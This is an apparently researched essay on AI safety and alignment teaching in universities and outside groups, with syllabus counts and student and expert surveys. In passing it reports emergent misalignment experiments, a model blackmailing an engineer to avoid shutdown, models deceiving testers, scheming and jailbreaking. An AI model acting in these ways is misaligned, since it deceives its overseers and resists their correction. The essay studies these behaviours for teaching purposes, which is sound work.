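In spring 2023, Boaz Barak's Harvard course on deep learning included a single three-hour lecture on AI safety. Barak discusses the lecture in *Thoughts on AI safety* (Windows on Theory, 2023). In fall 2025, Barak taught a whole graduate course on the subject, and 274 people filled in a form expressing interest in taking it.

Several other universities started courses on AI safety or alignment in the same period. A few professors had taught the subject before ChatGPT, mainly at Berkeley, but much of the teaching happened outside degree programs, in reading groups and online courses.

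### The few courses before ChatGPT

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 to study how people can keep control of increasingly capable AI. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists three graduate courses connected with the center. The first, "Human-Compatible AI", ran in spring 2016. In fall 2018, Russell and the researcher Andrew Critch taught "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence is AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. In spring 2020, Russell taught the third course with two philosophers and an economist. It was mainly about how a machine should make decisions for many people who want different things.

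Columbia's spring 2018 course *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* approached the subject through policy. Its required books included *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than they are. According to the course schedule, four of the 28 class meetings were about that book, and students also read two authors who doubted that machine intelligence would suddenly outpace ours. Later meetings covered jobs, bias and autonomous weapons. The reading list included "Machine Bias" and *Gender Shades* as well as research on alignment, so students encountered two traditions that most courses kept separate.

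Elsewhere, the subject came up in less demanding seminars. The University of Washington's *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) spent one 50-minute session on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from earlier that year that turned general worries about AI accidents into research questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way. Stanford's *CS 521* (2018) was a series of weekly talks on topics from reward hacking to safety in the car industry, and students could earn credit by attending six of the eight.

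Russell didn't want alignment to stay in special courses. In spring 2021, students in UC Berkeley's general AI course heard in their final lecture that the standard way of building AI leads to a loss of human control. One of the closing slides reads: "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". Most universities have since given the subject its own course instead.

### Why so much of the teaching grew outside degrees

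Universities had few people who could teach alignment. MIT hired Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley student, to start in fall 2021. Russell believed this was the first time a major university had hired someone whose job talk focused on the risks of misalignment. A department without such a person would have had to ask a professor from another field to learn the material.

Alignment and catastrophic risk were also hard to learn about. Many of the basic ideas were in blog posts and online discussions, and newcomers couldn't easily tell which had held up, so someone had to choose the readings and put them in order. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, which introduced a free course for people who already knew machine learning, says that new researchers get little from a bare list of posts and papers.

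The best-known attempt was AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run from 2021 by a Cambridge group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum. Participants met weekly in groups of four to six to discuss the readings, then worked on a project. The first half covered why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe, and the second half mostly covered technical proposals for preventing this. One round in 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, and the organizers offered facilitators of the next round $1,000 each.

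BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of this project, took over the course. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes BlueDot's current courses as mentored groups on alignment or governance, with the amount of hands-on technical work varying by track.

Student groups use a similar format. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) sets out eight weekly meetings, each with an hour of reading and an hour of discussion, and no homework. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) also lasts eight weeks and has no homework. The University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* is more like a research seminar, where one person presents a paper and the others discuss it. At Berkeley, undergraduates have taught an introductory AI safety course with two or three small projects, which makes it more like ordinary coursework.

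These groups cost little to run and can change their readings every term, while a new university course needs a professor and a place in the timetable. But the groups also aim to draw students into the field, which a university course usually does not. Brown's group, for example, presents its program as a first step toward a career in technical AI safety research. People who join probably take the risk seriously already, and the organizers have less reason than a professor to assign the best arguments that it is exaggerated.

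### The courses that began in 2023

Roger Grosse taught a graduate course on alignment at the University of Toronto in early 2024. As far as Grosse knew, it was the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, and three of the other four had started in the previous six months. Berkeley alone had offered three by 2020, so the count is probably too low, unless it deliberately leaves out some earlier courses. But other courses support Grosse's account of when alignment courses became more common.

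Hazan's *Teaching* dates Princeton's first seminar on AI safety and alignment to fall 2023. University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* probably ran in the same term, because its first class was on Monday 21 August, which matches the 2023 calendar. So did the class described in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023), which was open to students with no knowledge of AI.

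More courses followed over the next three years. Tan and colleagues taught a seven-week course at a Tokyo university in 2024. Princeton offered a new seminar, *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025), in spring 2025. That fall, UC San Diego offered *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025), and Harvard offered *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025). The University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) taught alignment in *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026) in spring 2026 and again in the fall, according to Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026). Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping announced a summer course, *AI Safety* (2026), at the University of Tübingen in Germany. The Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, has a fall course called *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026).

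| Term | University | Course | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Princeton | AI Safety & Alignment | Graduate students and undergraduates |
| Early 2024 | Toronto | AI alignment | Graduate students |
| 2024 | Shibaura Institute of Technology, Tokyo | Seven-week course on AI safety | Graduate and exchange students |
| By fall 2024 | Stanford | CS 120, on AI safety | Undergraduates |
| Spring 2025 | Princeton | AI Safety & Alignment, new version | Graduate students |
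| Fall 2025 | Harvard | AI Safety | Graduate level, with some undergraduates |
| Spring and fall 2026 | UMass Amherst | AI Alignment | Graduate students in computer science |
| Summer 2026 | Tübingen | AI Safety | Master's students |
| Fall 2026 | Toronto | Mathematics for AI Safety | Graduate students |

The first cluster of courses on alignment and catastrophic risk came in the first full academic year after ChatGPT's release, which is about as fast as a university can add a course. Chatbots were probably the main reason, but several famous AI researchers had also begun to warn publicly about human extinction in spring 2023. The supply of teachers was also growing independently of ChatGPT. For example, Jaime Fernández Fisac, a guest speaker in Princeton's 2025 seminar, became interested in the field when he attended Russell's 2016 course at Berkeley.

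### What a term on AI safety contains

The table below sorts the class meetings of three courses by main topic. The UMass course met twice a week for 75 minutes, and the other two met once a week for nearly three hours, so a UMass meeting was about half as long as one in the other courses.

| Main topic | Princeton, spring 2025 | Harvard, fall 2025 | UMass, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model what people want | 1 | 2 | 14 |
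| Attacks and misuse | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward hacking, deception, oversight and control | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy, economics and society | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Introductions, projects and other topics | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 26 |

All three courses include a class on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. They also all cover jailbreaking or related attacks, and methods for training a model on people's judgments. Their other topics differ a lot.

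UMass teaches alignment mainly as a branch of machine learning. Students start with systems that copy a person's behavior, then spend several weeks on ways to infer a goal from what someone does or prefers. Language models come later, and one class in mid-April is titled "AI risks". The catalog entry for the fall 2026 course mentions robots and self-driving cars but not deception or catastrophe. A student could learn much more there about how to give a machine the right goal than about what might happen if it has the wrong one.

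Harvard spent much more time on society, with classes on jobs, on military uses and surveillance, and on people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Princeton's readings on governance included law articles on liability and monopoly power.

On a generous estimate that counts the whole row on reward hacking, deception, oversight and control, loss of control took up between 15% and 17% of each course. The row includes classes on "scalable oversight", which means supervising a system at tasks that people can't judge well themselves, and Harvard's class on AI that builds better AI. But some of the material is ordinary engineering, such as several readings for Princeton's class on control about keeping machines like self-driving cars within safe limits. On a stricter count of only the classes with deception, scheming or self-improvement in the title, Harvard had two, UMass one and Princeton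 none.

Some of this material doesn't appear in class titles. In a class on specifying rewards, Princeton students could choose to debate the paper about the agent that ignored its coin. Barak planned to cover catastrophic risks in a class called "Capabilities vs. Safety".

Undergraduates at Stanford got a similar mixture in CS 120. The fall 2025 schedule had one lecture on supervising advanced AI and an optional one on what intelligence is and whether it "wants" anything. According to the syllabus, white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and students should consider how authors' positions shape their views. Deb Raji, the critic of AI ethics courses, was a guest speaker.

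The readings have changed more than the topics. Columbia's 2018 readings on loss of control were mostly arguments about machines that did not exist. Grosse's course in early 2024 covered idealized models of very powerful AI in the first half and practical work on language models in the second. By 2025, most of the readings at Harvard and Princeton were about experiments on real models. Some older theory is still taught, though. The main paper on Russell's assistance games, which Columbia assigned, was still among Princeton's suggested readings in 2025. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* draws on the same paper and on the original proof about off-switches, which Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates with Robbie the robot.

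### A course without programming

The seven-week course in Tokyo was aimed at different students. Tan and colleagues thought many of these students used AI tools constantly but had no vocabulary for the ways the tools fail. They also found that Japanese universities taught AI ethics more often than how to test a system for problems.

The 35 students met on Wednesdays for three and a half hours. They learned the basics of machine learning, then how generative models work, then alignment. Invited speakers covered topics such as corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it. The students wrote no code. In groups of five or six, they picked a risk, such as a chatbot that invents facts, worked out who it might harm, and planned how to test for the risk and reduce it.

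In a survey at the end of the course, 84% of the 19 students who replied said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Students are poor judges of their own learning, and almost half the class didn't reply. More impressively, one project later became a paper at a workshop of a major machine learning conference.

The weekly plan has no class on jobs, although Tan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 58% of Japanese students named unemployment as their main moral concern about AI and only 3% named malicious AI.

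### Harvard's course, from application to evaluation

Before planning the course, Barak asked for advice in *Call for suggestions* (2025). Barak listed risks ranging from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control, and intended about 80% of the course to be technical. An employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, wanted the course to spend a large share of its time on scheming, in which a model pretends to have the goals its developers want. Someone else suggested mathematical theory about how an agent can trust a more capable one. Barak replied that the course would stay "very empirical".

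Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* explains that Barak limited enrollment to keep discussion manageable and computing costs down. To apply, students had to reproduce a version of a result called emergent misalignment by early August, a month before classes began. In the original experiment, researchers trained a language model to write code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave people. Later work produced the same effect in much smaller models, so students could try it themselves. Harvard reimbursed them up to $40 for computing.

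COMPAS gave instructors a way to assign homework on bias, but they long had nothing similar for loss of control. Experiments like this one begin to fill part of that gap. Students who reproduce the result learn how easily training can go wrong. The model in the assignment has bad goals, or at least talks as if it does, but anyone can delete it, so the exercise doesn't show whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

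The course kept to this method. For the midterm, each group reproduced one of five safety papers and changed something, such as the model or the data, to see whether the result held. The final project was a short research paper and a poster. In most weeks, volunteers also ran a small experiment on the lecture topic. The one planned for the class on scheming was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals can lead a model to lie. Many papers in the field report that a technique worked once, so checking their results is useful to the field as well as good training for students.

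Harvard (2025) collected evaluations from 44 of the course's 65 students, 35 of whom gave an overall rating. Their average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99. The whole class would only have matched the department average if the other 30 students had rated the course about 3.5 on average, which is possible. Students who had worked through part of the summer to get in were also likely to be enthusiastic anyway.

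The weak point was feedback on students' work, rated 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Several students complained that project details came late, and some wanted more technical depth. Students worked about five and a half hours a week outside class, and most found the difficulty moderate or low.

More than half of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans said the course had affected them "quite a bit" or more. Students' opinions about the risk changed in different ways. One student now considered AI safety the most important problem in the world. Another took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected the harm to come from job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third student had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI".

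### Who pays the teachers?

Barak works part-time at Harvard and part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. The syllabus discloses this as a potential conflict of interest, tells students whom to contact if it bothers them, and says Barak would be glad to see graduates work for OpenAI's competitors.

In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), written a few weeks into the term, Barak explains that the problem goes beyond intentions, because OpenAI employees are easier to invite and OpenAI's methods are the ones Barak knows best. Barak tried to bring in a range of speakers but was "not yet sure how well I am navigating this issue". The course may also influence OpenAI. After students wrote their own rules for how a model should behave, Barak thought the discussion might inform future changes to OpenAI's rules.

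The syllabus lists ten guest speakers: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and two from independent research groups. OpenAI's chief economist gave the class on AI's economic effects. That choice is probably the hardest to defend, because a company that sells AI has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, and many university economists study the question.

One student wrote in the evaluation that the course took the industry's work on safety "as gospel". The student wanted the class to challenge its guests more and thought posting the lectures on YouTube discouraged argument. Most classmates seem to have felt differently, since 27 of the 29 who answered said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students who feel free to speak may still not hear the strongest criticism, because a company's safety researcher can explain well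 how the company tests its models but is less likely to argue that it should stop building them.

Other courses have similar ties to AI companies. Barak also presented an OpenAI training method as a guest speaker in Princeton's 2025 seminar. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, spoke at Harvard, Princeton and Stanford within eight months. At UC San Diego, the AI company Thinking Machines gave students access to its tool for training models, and Wang states that sponsors don't influence content or grades. Many of these ties are hard to avoid while companies have the largest models and employ many of the people who study them.

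Princeton's seminar had a partial remedy. Henderson had students debate research papers in panels of one presenter, two critics and two defenders. The critics had to be specific, for example by naming a missing experiment rather than just calling the experiments weak. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate. Papers from AI companies were treated like any others, and students didn't need courage to criticize them because they were assigned to do it.

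### Who takes these courses?

The students in these courses are mostly graduate students and advanced undergraduates who chose the subject. Harvard asked for experience with proofs, probability and training a neural network. UMass has no formal prerequisites but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning, and its fall 2026 class is open only to graduate students in computer science. The Fields Institute course is easier to join because people can attend online and students at partner universities pay nothing. However, it takes at most 60 students and expects each to aim for a new research result.

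Fourteen of the Harvard students said the course counted toward a degree requirement, so not everyone took it purely out of interest. But they could have met that requirement with another course, without spending part of August on an entrance assignment.

Stanford's CS 120 requires less. It offers an optional review of machine learning in the first week, and the final project can be a literature review or a set of policy recommendations instead of an experiment. But students still have to choose it from a long list of electives.

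## How much of this reached ordinary students?

The new courses on alignment reach the students who choose them. To find out what other students are taught, researchers collect published course outlines and count the topics in each category. The studies with detailed topic breakdowns have no separate category for either alignment or catastrophic risk. Before ChatGPT, the closest category was "Future of AI", which appeared in about a quarter of specialized AI ethics courses. In 2025, "AI safety and robustness" appeared in about one in 280 Indian computing courses.

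An ordinary computer science student probably heard about bias or privacy for an hour or two, if at all, and about catastrophic risk only if an instructor cared about it. The evidence is patchy, though, and some of the figures are easy to misread.

### Counts from before ChatGPT

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, analyzed 115 syllabi that instructors had added to a public list. These courses covered technology ethics in general, so AI was one subject among many.

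Garrett and colleagues looked specifically at AI in 31 standalone ethics courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical courses from 12. After bias, the most common topics in the standalone courses were automation and robots (71%) and law and policy (55%). Privacy was an explicit topic in 32% of them. Only two of the 31 syllabi mentioned a traditional ethical theory such as utilitarianism.

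Technical courses are a better guide to what ordinary students heard, and few of them mentioned ethics. The 20 in this sample came from an earlier search of 186 courses on AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading American departments. Only 36 of the 186 mentioned bias, privacy or any other ethical topic, and some of those 36 were ethics courses. One technical course was to cover ethics "if time allows".

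Javed and colleagues used a topic model to analyze 166 AI ethics syllabi from 105 universities; 116 of the syllabi were from North America. A topic model is a program that groups words that tend to appear together in the same documents, and people then name each group. For example, it grouped "decision", "law", "explain" and "responsibility", and the researchers called that topic "Responsibility". Five of the ten topics it found were about grades, presentations and other course administration. The other five were media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

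Javed and colleagues published a short version of this study in 2023. It uses the same 166 syllabi, which they analyzed in January 2021, so despite its publication date it is not evidence about teaching after ChatGPT.

The three studies also overlap. Garrett and colleagues took some of their courses from the 115 that Fiesler and colleagues had analyzed, and Javed and colleagues found 123 of their 166 courses on a later version of the same public list. All three studies found that bias, privacy and responsibility were common topics, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

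### Counts from after ChatGPT

*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), the largest recent American count, examined 955 syllabi for AI-related courses at leading universities and found AI ethics in 83 of them, or 8.7%. Most of the 83 were technical courses that spent one or two sessions on ethics.

More than two million undergraduates are studying computing in India. In *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) reviewed 3,395 computing syllabi from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found AI ethics in 75 of the syllabi, or 2.2%.

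| Time spent on AI ethics | Indian courses |
|---|---|
| One session | 45 |
| Two sessions | 15 |
| Three to five sessions | 10 |
| The whole course | 5 |

None of the 75 syllabi described an assignment or exam specifically on AI ethics. More than 90% listed no reading on ethics and relied on general textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's. Some students therefore had a textbook that discusses human extinction, but nothing in the syllabi suggests that instructors assigned those pages. One private university offered a degree in AI and machine learning in which no course covered AI ethics.

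*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) analyzed a much smaller set of 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025, found through Google. Fourteen came from departments outside science and engineering, so the set is better evidence of what universities teach about AI ethics in general than of what computer science students learn.

### Why the figures don't form a trend

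Before ChatGPT's release, 36 of 186 American AI courses, or 19%, mentioned ethics. Afterwards the figure was 8.7%. This difference does not show that any department cut its teaching of ethics, because the earlier search covered only 20 departments with strong reputations, included courses that were entirely about ethics, and counted borderline cases.

The American and Indian percentages are also hard to compare, even though the two studies share an author. Suppose a university offers 100 computing courses, 20 of them about AI, and two of those 20 include a lecture on ethics. A researcher who counts only AI courses will report 10%, while one who counts all computing courses, as Mittal and colleagues did, will report 2%. This difference could explain much of the gap between 8.7% and 2.2%.

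The percentages are also shares of courses, not of students. If one of those two lectures is in a compulsory course, every student at the university has the chance to hear it. If both are in electives, most students may hear neither, but the percentage will still be 2%. Adding ten technical electives on AI also lowers a department's percentage, even if it keeps all its lectures on ethics.

Public syllabi are an odd sample, because fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions published detailed course information on their websites. The 75 courses with AI ethics came from 22 universities, so perhaps half of the universities that the researchers could properly check taught it in at least one course. That share is much higher than the 2.2% figure, though both come from the same data.

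In the United States, Andrews and colleagues asked for syllabi online and at a conference on computing and equity, where people should have been keen to help, but received very few. Many syllabi are behind university logins. Instructors who post theirs are probably prouder of them than average, so the published courses probably look better than the rest.

Hooper and a colleague, Stephanie Lunn, have come closer to a direct comparison. Their paper *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis* used language-processing software to analyze 45 public syllabi. According to Hooper, another of their papers compared syllabi from before and after ChatGPT and found that the topics had changed. It called for more teaching about AI's global effects and about sustainability. The change could mean that instructors revised their courses, or that different instructors had started posting their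 syllabi.

### Where catastrophic risk appears in the counts

The table lists whatever each study reports that comes closest to catastrophic risk, alignment or AI safety.

| Study | Syllabi | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | 115 technology ethics courses, by 2019 | Large-scale social or environmental harm in some courses |
| Garrett and colleagues | 31 AI ethics courses, by 2020 | "Future of AI" in 26%; the existential threat of AI is part of "Philosophy/Morality", in 45% |
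| Garrett and colleagues | 20 technical AI courses, by 2020 | Not among the common topics |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 AI ethics courses, by January 2021 | No such topic; "robot", "machine" and "future" are among the words under philosophy |
| Mittal and colleagues | 3,395 computing courses, June 2025 | "AI safety and robustness" in 12 courses; value misalignment is part of a category found in 8 |
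| Hooper | 24 AI ethics courses, 2023–2025 | 9 of 285 topics concern distant or hypothetical AI |
| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 955 AI-related courses, published 2026 | Not among the common themes |

The highest figures, from Garrett and colleagues, are hard to interpret because the categories were broad. "Future of AI" included superintelligence, the singularity and the future of human jobs. Some of these courses covered the public disagreement between Elon Musk, who called for early regulation of AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who considered such fears harmful. The philosophy category ranged from existential threats to human dignity and the meaning of life. A course could count toward either percentage without mentioning extinction, and courses that did mention it may have done so only briefly.

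Garrett and colleagues also left out any category that they found in fewer than five syllabi, so a reader of the study wouldn't know if four of the 31 courses had taught alignment. A topic model can also miss rare topics because it picks up words that recur across many documents. The resulting lists of words can be ambiguous too. Javed and colleagues suggest that "robot" and "machine" might point to Bostrom's worry about machines that surpass people, but that the words might equally come from classes on programming ethics into machines, or on robots in war and in the care of the elderly.

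The Indian figures are more informative because the sample includes ordinary technical courses. The "safety and robustness" category mostly covers reliability, resistance to attacks, and reinforcement learning that avoids dangerous actions. The category that includes value misalignment also covers misinformation and prompt injection. Even if all 20 entries in these two categories were separate courses that discussed alignment, they would make up 0.6% of the 3,395 courses.

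Mittal and colleagues were aware of the subject. Their background section describes a safety test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it cites a warning about biological and nuclear risks. They would probably have reported a category for such dangers if the syllabi had contained enough material on them.

Hooper's nine topics could come from nine different courses or from two or three. They fall under "Beyond the Horizon", the category for artificial general intelligence, the singularity and other hypothetical scenarios. Problems with today's AI go under "Here and Now", which has 127 topics. A class on experiments in which current models deceive their testers would probably go there too, next to bias and deepfakes. The count of nine may therefore be too low, especially now that courses on loss of control rely more on such experiments than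 on thought experiments. Environmental effects also came up nine times, which Hooper considers far too few. Hooper's checklist for instructors also includes existential risk.

Search terms also affect which courses a syllabus study finds. Hooper searched for "AI ethics" courses, syllabi and curricula, and was unlikely to find Harvard's or Princeton's courses on AI safety. Syllabus studies therefore miss some of the teaching about catastrophic risk, but much less of what ordinary students hear, because the courses on AI safety are small and optional.

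Most of these courses have only an hour or two for AI ethics, and the syllabi that give details mostly list privacy, bias and accountability. Some lecturers whose syllabi say only "ethics" or "societal impact" surely spend that time on extinction instead.

### Do degrees in AI require more?

Even students who major in AI often don't have to take a course on responsible or ethical AI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* covers 569 institutions that produce 86% of American computer science graduates. In April 2026, 25 of the 66 AI majors with complete public requirements (37.9%) required such a course, as did 21 of 87 AI minors (24.1%).

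It isn't clear how many of the majors require a course on AI safety. The researchers sorted AI courses into 13 types, including robotics, computer vision and "Responsible/Ethical AI", but safety isn't one of them. They probably counted any required safety course under ethics or "Miscellaneous AI". Majors that don't require an ethics course may still cover some ethics elsewhere, for example in the general AI course that 92% of the majors require.

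These degrees also reach few people so far. The researchers cite a Stanford report that found that only 104 students at 19 American universities graduated with a bachelor's degree in AI in 2023. The number of degree programs is growing quickly, though. The researchers counted 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April.

Most students take an ordinary computer science degree, so it matters more whether those departments follow CS2023, but the evidence is thin. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* mentions a 2026 comparison of AI courses worldwide with CS2023. The comparison found a good match, but it relied on counting words and grouping courses with similar names. The guidelines' AI core includes bias, fairness and privacy for every student, yet 872 of the 955 American syllabi contained no AI ethics. Students can therefore take many AI courses without studying these topics, although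 departments may still follow the guidelines by covering them in a single compulsory course.

### What British teachers say

For *Evaluating UK academics' perspectives of ethics education within computer science degree programmes*, O'Shea (2024) sent a survey to academics at 15 British universities and received 32 replies. Of the respondents, 24 said that their institution taught ethics in its computing degrees, and the other eight said that there were no plans to start.

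About 92% of respondents to a question on training said they had received none in how to teach computing ethics, and 62.5% of respondents to another question said they needed more. O'Shea's list of topics includes data breaches, stereotypes, biased data, and the use of rewards to manipulate people, as in gambling. Two respondents mentioned generative AI. Catastrophic risk and alignment are not on the list.

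Thirty-two volunteers can't represent British computing, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply. O'Shea writes that 75% of the people whose institutions didn't teach ethics disagreed that a lack of expertise was the reason, but the published table shows 75% agreeing, in a row that adds up to more than 100%. The finding about training is more believable, and it matters more for alignment than for privacy. A lecturer can prepare a class on data breaches from the news, but would need to study before explaining why a machine might resist correction.

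### What students worry about

Few surveys test what students know about AI risk, but some researchers have measured their concern about it. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025 to rate their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. Most respondents were graduate students in computer science or data science at one private American university.

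Misuse worried students most, at 4.01, followed by privacy at 3.98 and misinformation at 3.95. Autonomous weapons scored 3.81 and job losses 3.69. Bias ranked second to last, at 3.37, even though it has been the standard lesson in AI ethics for years. Perhaps students who have learned to measure bias fear it less, or perhaps the students surveyed were never taught about it.

"General AI risks" ranked last, at 2.99. This score doesn't show that students were unworried about loss of control, because the label is too vague to tell what they had in mind. The 12 risks did not include loss of control or extinction, so students who worried about either had no obvious place to say so.

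Yu and colleagues also described ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and asked how risky each one was without naming the risks. The average rating was 2.98, compared with 3.70 for the named risks. (The paper also gives the lower figure as 3.10, but the ratings for the ten uses average 2.98.) For privacy, the rating fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the risk wasn't named.

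Yu and colleagues conclude that students recognize a risk when someone names it but often overlook it in practice. This is plausible, and it would be a good reason to teach with cases. But a smart-home assistant is a fairly mild threat to privacy, and someone very worried about mass surveillance could still reasonably give it a 3. The students also took context into account. They rated drones that respond to threats automatically as the riskiest of the ten uses and were least willing to see them adopted.

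### Do the experts know the basic ideas?

Students are unlikely to learn about alignment from professors who know little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts on how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of those who replied were academic researchers.

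The four safety ideas range from general to obscure. The alignment problem and scalable oversight are standard topics in courses on AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. An example is Minsky's imaginary program that takes over the Earth's resources to prove a theorem. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to give AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.

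| Idea | Area | Academics who had never or only heard of it | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 0% | 2% |
| The alignment problem | AI safety | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 63% | 58% |
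| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 80% | 77% |

Field's summary says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the table contradicts this. It shows that 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% may refer to people who knew the idea fairly well. The 37% figure is safer to use, and it still means that most of these experts couldn't have taught the idea without reading up on it.

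The result is less damning because many of the experts were also unfamiliar with a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. Of the experts, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. By that measure, they knew the alignment problem better. People often use an idea for years without knowing its textbook name, so a researcher who doesn't know the term may well understand that a machine with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

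The sample probably makes experts look more familiar with AI safety than they are. About 9% of respondents worked on it, partly because Field invited researchers from a safety fellowship. People who had never thought about the subject were also less likely to answer a survey about it. But the study came out in February 2025, and experts have had many more chances to come across these ideas since.

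More than three quarters of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks and 42% thought AI that outperforms the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to start by explaining the basics. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show that a lecture on instrumental convergence would change anyone's mind.

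Thirty-five percent of the experts agreed that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Russell and Norvig had explained in their textbook five years earlier why a machine with a fixed goal might try to prevent being turned off.

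## Should every computer science student be taught about catastrophic risk?

If universities required a class on catastrophic risk, many of the people teaching it would think the danger is exaggerated, as 43% of the experts in Field's survey did. Lecturers often teach ideas they doubt, so this doesn't rule out a requirement, but it makes the reasons for one matter more. Most of the published arguments come from a wider dispute about how much attention catastrophic risk deserves, and a good argument in that dispute may still be a poor reason to add an hour to a compulsory course.

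### The case for requiring it

The most practical argument for teaching every student is that graduates will build and run AI systems, and after they graduate there may be nobody to make them study safety or check that they understand it. The white paper from NUS-Google Workshops points out that computer science, unlike civil engineering, has no widely accepted system for holding a human professional accountable for the work.

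Very few graduates will train the most powerful models. Most will write software for places like banks, hospitals and shops, and many of them will decide what an AI agent may do without asking, such as moving money or deleting records. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that AI will develop a will to survive and turn on people, but she warns in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it is only role-playing. That is a strong reason to teach every student how to limit an agent's access, but less of a reason to teach them all about superintelligence.

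Supporters can also point to the researchers who take the danger seriously. Yoshua Bengio, whose 2016 textbook on deep learning had no chapter on safety, now argues for "agnostic prudence". Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that governments don't step in:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price a midsize company can afford.
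- *B*: if so, someone will tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: existing defenses will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

Someone who puts *A* at 50%, *B* and *C* at 30% each, and *D* at 80% gets a risk of about 5%. Someone who agrees about *B* and *C* but puts *A* at 10% and *D* at 99% gets about one in 2,000. Their answers differ by a factor of 100, although they agree on how likely people are to misuse or mishandle such a system. A class could do this exercise in twenty minutes, and students would learn which of their beliefs most affects their answer. They might also notice that the formula treats *B* and *C* as independent, which is doubtful, because a society careless enough to allow one would probably allow the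 other.

Bengio adds that even a small probability deserves attention when the harm would be so great. UC San Diego's *Lecture12 existential risk* compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists, multiplied by an infinite reward, outweighs everything else. The comparison is a weaker objection to Bengio's argument than to those that rely on a tiny probability, because he expected superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years. The lecture shows that an instructor can teach catastrophic risk without endorsing the case for it.

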